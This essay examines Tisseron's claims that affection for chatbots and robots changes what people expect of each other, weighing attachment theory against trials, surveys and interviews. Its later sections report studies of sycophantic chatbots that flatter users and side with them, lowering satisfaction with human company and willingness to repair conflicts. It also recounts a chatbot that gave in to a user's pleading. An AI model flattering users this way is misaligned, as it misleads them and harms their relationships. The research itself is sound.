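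Attachment theory connects a mother's care with romantic love. According to Sciences Humaines' *L’attachement, un lien vital* (2019), a small child needs a parental figure who offers a safe haven, and this relationship becomes the child's lifelong model for dealing with other people. Infants receive care long before they can give any, so if adults look for that early care in a chatbot, the lack of reciprocity may not bother them. This would also explain why one program can serve as therapist, friend and lover in the same week. In the example of the couple with a companion robot, Paul may want to be looked after more than he wants an easier version of Anne.

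The model leaves out much of romantic love. Lovers desire each other, want to be chosen over other people, and often want to give care as well as receive it. Tisseron's earlier remark about customisation reverses the roles by making the user who brings a machine into the world its parent. A real mother also has a bond with her child, which *L’attachement, les soins et le cerveau parental* treats as closely linked to the infant's attachment. A chatbot can only imitate that bond.

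Winnicott, whose work on soft toys Tisseron used in 2015, held that a "good enough" mother adapts almost completely to her baby at first and then less and less, as the child learns to cope with frustration. A company that makes its money from users' attachment has little reason to let its product disappoint them in this useful way.

"Attachment" may also not be the right word. COMETS uses it for any lasting emotional bond with a person, an animal or an object, and notes that the psychologist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, used it more narrowly, for a child's basic need for a figure who provides comfort and security. Atlantico's *Jusqu'où vont réellement les relations entre IA et intelligence artificielle ?* (2026) reports that some users find comfort in chatbots and feel distress when they disappear, but that researchers do not yet know whether this amounts to a true attachment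 bond. The idea of an attachment economy holds under the broad meaning, since any bond that keeps people paying is enough, but the comparison with a mother depends on Bowlby's narrower one.

### From tool to colleague

In 2018 Tisseron wanted robots to remain tools wherever a relationship is involved. At Ludoviales in 2026 he said we must learn to treat AI "as colleagues rather than tools". The two positions are compatible, because the 2018 rule concerned who should teach or nurse people, while the later advice concerns how far to trust what a machine produces. Tisseron thought AI made too many errors to be used like a calculator, which people rarely check, whereas a sensible person reads a colleague's draft before signing it. A teacher could follow both rules by staying in charge of the class and having pupils check the chatbot's answers.

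The word "colleague" is still a problem, because Tisseron had warned in 2020 about admitting machines to our circle of relationships, and colleagues belong to that circle. COMETS lists "a favourite colleague" among the roles a machine can play for someone attached to it, along with friend, pet and spouse. Guillaud (2026), in *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA*, presents the opposite approach of the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie, who want people to describe AI systems by what they do, attribute actions to the humans who use them, and avoid comparisons with human thought. Their vocabulary would encourage checking just as well, without suggesting that the machine is a person.

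Tisseron's advice makes more sense for someone who already treats a chatbot as a mother, because a colleague is a more distant relation. A person in love seems unlikely to follow it. He was speaking about education, where checking an answer does no harm, but checking whether a lover's declarations are true is usually a sign that the relationship is in trouble.

The reason he gave for the change also affects his older fear that people would come to prefer predictable robots to unpredictable humans. In Fourcaud's account of the 2026 talk, AI is itself neither fully reliable nor predictable. The fear still applies if it concerns temperament, because a chatbot may invent a historical date or give strange advice but will be available at any hour and pleasant. In October 2025 Labourdette, in *For More Interactions with Machines*, credited Tisseron with the view that talking with machines matters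 less than not being machines towards each other, which, if accurate, means his main concern had changed less than his vocabulary.

### Remedies for machines without bodies

Many of Tisseron's earlier remedies no longer apply, because a ban on childlike faces does not affect a voice and a chatbot has no casing to make transparent. In the 2020 debate he focused on children and their parents. He said smart speakers were unsuitable for children under three, and probably under six, partly because children only begin to understand other people's minds at about four and a half. He also wanted parents to know what data the speakers collect, and he criticised an Amazon advertisement in which a speaker is the children's only companion all day until their father appears at bedtime.

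Devillers agreed about young children, but did not want to leave the work to parents. She favoured more transparent products, public education through theatre and the arts, and a European version of a Californian law that requires designers to tell users whether they are talking to a machine or a human. Tisseron did not want to wait for legislation. He compared robotics to the car industry in 1920, before anyone worried about making the passenger compartment safe, and said the state had then left manufacturers alone for fifty years.

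COMETS consulted Tisseron and Dumouchel for its opinion. It shares many of Tisseron's worries but is more cautious about the evidence, saying that clear, scientifically validated conclusions are still hard to draw. It also addresses the public-sector researchers whose work makes machines easier to love, a group Tisseron seldom mentions. Some model the hesitations of human speech to make a program seem more empathetic, or use gender stereotypes to strengthen users' bond with it. The committee asks researchers to study ethics and to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of giving a machine a human form or simulated emotions, whereas Tisseron's book had proposed forbidding the human form.

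People bond with machines even when they know they are machines, so reminding them is probably the weakest measure against attachment. Limits on how far designers may personify a chatbot, which COMETS endorses, would be more effective. Treating AI as a common good, a proposal that Élucid's introduction attributes to Tisseron, might also be more effective because it would change who profits from the bond, but the introduction does not explain how it would work. Official proposals in France have stayed closer to his 2020 advice. In November, *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau* (Blick, 2026) covered an expert report to President Macron that called for the protection of minors and more education about AI.

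COMETS's most useful request may be for large, long-term studies of people who use these machines in ordinary life, and for an observatory to collect the data. It wants researchers to examine how widespread use affects relationships between humans as well as users' bonds with the machines. Such studies would test whether someone like Paul does lose patience with Anne.

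## Whether machine affection changes what people expect of each other

Tisseron predicted that people who grow used to an attentive machine will lose patience with each other and, at worst, expect a human partner to be as available and predictable as the machine. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether time with a machine changes how people react when a partner refuses them, argues with them or changes plans. Most studies instead measure loneliness or time spent with other people, and either can change while expectations stay the same. In the earlier example, Paul might feel less lonely with his robot but still resent Anne's moods. Or he might spend every evening with the robot without thinking Anne unreasonable for wanting some quiet.

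Researchers also have to account for the possibility that users were lonely or impatient before they had the machine, which they can do by randomly assigning who uses it.

### Bisconti's account of the carry-over

A habit formed with a machine might never reach human relationships. An actor who plays a murderer every night for weeks does not become more violent at home. Piercosma Bisconti, a researcher at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, uses this example against critics of sex robots who assume that people will repeat elsewhere whatever they practise. He argues that habits spread when nothing "mediates" the satisfaction of a desire, and describes three kinds of mediation:

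- limits in the thing itself, such as the single bottle of water that a thirsty person in the desert has to ration;
- social rules, like those of boxing, or the agreement between a sex worker and a client;
- symbolic distance, as when someone tears up a photograph of a former partner and knows that the partner is unharmed.

Someone who uses a sex robot at home has no agreement to respect, and symbolic distance shrinks as robots become more lifelike. Bisconti thought the robots of the time were still too crude for habits formed with them to carry over to people, but he expected engineers to improve them enough for that to happen.

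A robot responds as a person does, but it is at its owner's disposal like any other object. Its owner may come to expect people to be just as available, and so become less able to tolerate frustration in relationships. Bisconti bases this argument on Winnicott's account of infancy, in which a hungry baby rages at a mother who does not come at once. If she neither gives in nor retaliates, the baby discovers that she exists outside his fantasies and that he cannot control her. A robot that always fits its owner's fantasy could undo that lesson.

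Massa, Bisconti and Nardi (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots*, extend the theory to companion robots in general. They argue that such a robot need not flatter anyone, because it cannot refuse any role its user gives it. They call this "passive collusion". Their example is Andy, an elderly man in one of Turkle's studies, who treated a doll as his former wife though he knew it was a toy.

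Tisseron's explanation relies more on comparison. People seem worse because the machine is more pleasant company. In Bisconti's explanation, Paul could go on preferring Anne and still cope less well with her, because he has had less practice at being frustrated. They also differ over how far knowing what the machine is protects the user. Tisseron's "double posture" resembles Bisconti's symbolic distance, since in both the user remembers that knowledge. But Massa and colleagues consider deception largely irrelevant, and Andy was never deceived.

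Bisconti would rather see sex robots in dedicated venues than in private homes, and wants the robots to stop responding if a user becomes violent. By contrast, people can use companion apps in bed, at work and between messages to friends. However, an app has no body, and Massa and colleagues expect a body to make the effect stronger.

They also propose an experiment in which volunteers would exercise every day for two weeks with the small humanoid robot Nao, which would praise one group constantly and treat the other neutrally. Before and after the two weeks, each volunteer would meet a human trainer who deliberately criticises them, while sensors record heart rate, muscle tension and other signs of stress. If the theory is right, the praised group will react more strongly to the trainer the second time. The 2022 paper contains no results, but a person's reaction to someone frustrating is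 the right thing to measure.

### Loneliness, dependence and company

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial on different outcomes, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). A participant given a personal prompt might ask ChatGPT for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for.

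The table gives the main regression coefficients, adjusted for participants' earlier scores. A negative number means less of the outcome, and a dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal, compared with open-ended talk | Longer daily use (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
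| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The randomised differences are small, and those for voice go against Tisseron's 2020 prediction. He expected a voice to create an illusion of presence and so make people dependent, but in this trial people who typed were more dependent than people who spoke for the same length of time. Participants did spend longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4), which fits his claim that a more attentive machine is more gratifying. The advantages of voice faded with longer daily use. The comparison at equal usage is imperfect because voice affected how long people talked, and adjusting for that time can reintroduce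 differences between groups that random assignment had removed.

People who used the chatbot longest ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but Fang and colleagues had not assigned them to use it longer. A breakup during the study, for example, might have led a participant to talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends, without either change causing the other. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

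The trial's dependence scale covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is close to Tisseron's idea of robot dependence. The average score was only 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. None of the trial's four outcomes concerns patience with other people, so it doesn't test the claim about changed expectations.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include people who used no chatbot, randomly assigning 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika made no significant overall difference to loneliness, relationships or social health, a measure that includes how people feel about the things they do with others. This slightly weakens the claim that machine company makes people less tolerant, since less tolerant people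 would probably enjoy doing things with others less. But the participants were paid volunteers, and ten minutes a day with an app they had not chosen is very little compared with Paul's evenings.

Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika, such as consciousness, also reported that it affected their relationships more. That fits Tisseron's view that more is at stake once people believe in the machine. However, the score counted helpful and harmful effects alike, and the correlation doesn't show that seeing Replika as humanlike caused those effects.

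In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (a coefficient of −0.10), and the reduction was still present two weeks after people resumed using AI. During the longer break, participants also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

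Affection probably had little to do with it, since 84% of the participants used AI most often for productivity. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Without ChatGPT, Paul might ask Anne to look over a letter. People can therefore lose contact simply because AI is convenient, without any change in what they expect of each other. The result does not affect Tisseron's four-step argument, but it supports his call for humanising robots, which would send people back to each other.

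### The Gallup survey

In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while Век's *Исследование* (2026) gives 15,925. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

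The link between AI use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations. Lonely people may turn to AI, time with AI may make people lonelier, or some other circumstance, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. Statisticians can adjust for the circumstances they have measured, but a single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot settle which explanation is right.

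The survey is more informative about whether machines are more gratifying than people. Respondents considered their in-person friendships the strongest, and in most countries they were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends gave it a high rating, but only 12% in Poland did. For most young people, then, the survey weakens the claim that a machine's attention is better than a friend's. Gault notes the researchers' warning that respondents may have different expectations of an AI companion and a human friend. Such a difference would itself be reassuring, because Tisseron fears that people will come to judge both by the same standard.

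### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

The closest test so far of whether chatbots change what people expect of each other concerns advice rather than romance. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. They compared a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to support users' views, with a neutral one that presented several perspectives.

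In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined taking it to someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and was more pronounced for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. These participants also felt less need to talk about the problem further.

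A longer experiment had 1,364 participants, and those with a chatbot held twelve conversations with it over three weeks. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They did not spend significantly less time with others. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

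That pattern fits Tisseron's explanation better than Bisconti's. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how well participants felt other people understood them, but they found human company less satisfying when the chatbot came close to matching it. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so their earlier disappointments cannot explain the result. The main effect, a greater readiness to take personal problems to the chatbot, was also not concentrated among people with weak social ties.

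The experiment therefore supports the claim that a gratifying machine can make people less content with each other. It is weaker evidence that such a machine changes what they expect of each other, because Paul can enjoy Anne's company less without thinking that she owes him more. Ibrahim and colleagues still end with a warning very close to Tisseron's, that AI may lead people "to expect from one another what only AI can deliver".

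Two other randomised studies, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), come closer to measuring tolerance of conflict. Flattering responses about a conflict left participants less willing to repair it than less flattering ones did, by 28% in a hypothetical chat and 10% in a live one. This suggests that a flattering chatbot would make Paul less willing to apologise to Anne. But it could do so without changing his habits, because the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A friend who always took Paul's side might have the same effect.

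### People with AI partners

Most of the evidence on how romantic use affects expectations comes from interviews, and some of the earlier ones conflict with Tisseron's view. The Canadian site Pieuvre.ca summarises a 2022 study in which Spanish researchers interviewed 14 Replika users. Nine felt some attachment to their Replika, and three called it their romantic partner. Users said that talking to it encouraged them to be more open, more tolerant and happier in the real world, although one showed signs of dependence. In another 2022 study, Norwegian researchers followed 25 regular users for twelve weeks. Ten had ended the relationship by then, which suggests that a machine's constant attention doesn't satisfy everyone for long.

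Later interviews, for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), were more mixed. Eight of the people interviewed saw AI relationships as a complement to real-life romance, but one of the eight said she had become less tolerant of her friends, and even of her pet, because an AI pet was so much more convenient.

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Several described what Tisseron had predicted. One man treated the chatbot Grok as a "perfect model" and said that he now noticed people's bad qualities more easily. Another wanted a future girlfriend to be "a little more obedient". He knew this wasn't realistic but could not help wishing for it, so knowing what the chatbot was had not fully kept it from affecting what he wanted in a partner.

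Other participants said they had become better partners or friends. One woman learned to tell a boyfriend she was upset before she lost her temper with him. Another became more patient when people lashed out at her, but found it harder to comfort anyone because she was used to receiving comfort without having to give it.

Higher expectations were sometimes reasonable, too. A woman whose former boyfriend never listened decided she wanted one who did. This would be a problem only if she expected him to listen in the middle of the night, every night. Another woman's expectations fell. She felt her AI companion had already given her an ideal relationship, and thought she could accept a loveless marriage if her family arranged one.

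One case fits Bisconti's theory particularly well. A woman told a chatbot that she loved it, and for three or four days it turned her down and advised her to love someone in the real world. She kept pleading until it agreed to be her partner. In Winnicott's terms, the machine failed to survive her frustration, whereas a person could have kept refusing. It is unclear from her account whether she would press a person in the same way.

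These interviews support the claim that machine affection changes some people's expectations, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether it would have happened anyway. They also rely on participants' judgements of their own behaviour. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". She did not think this was a big problem, but the researchers did not interview him.
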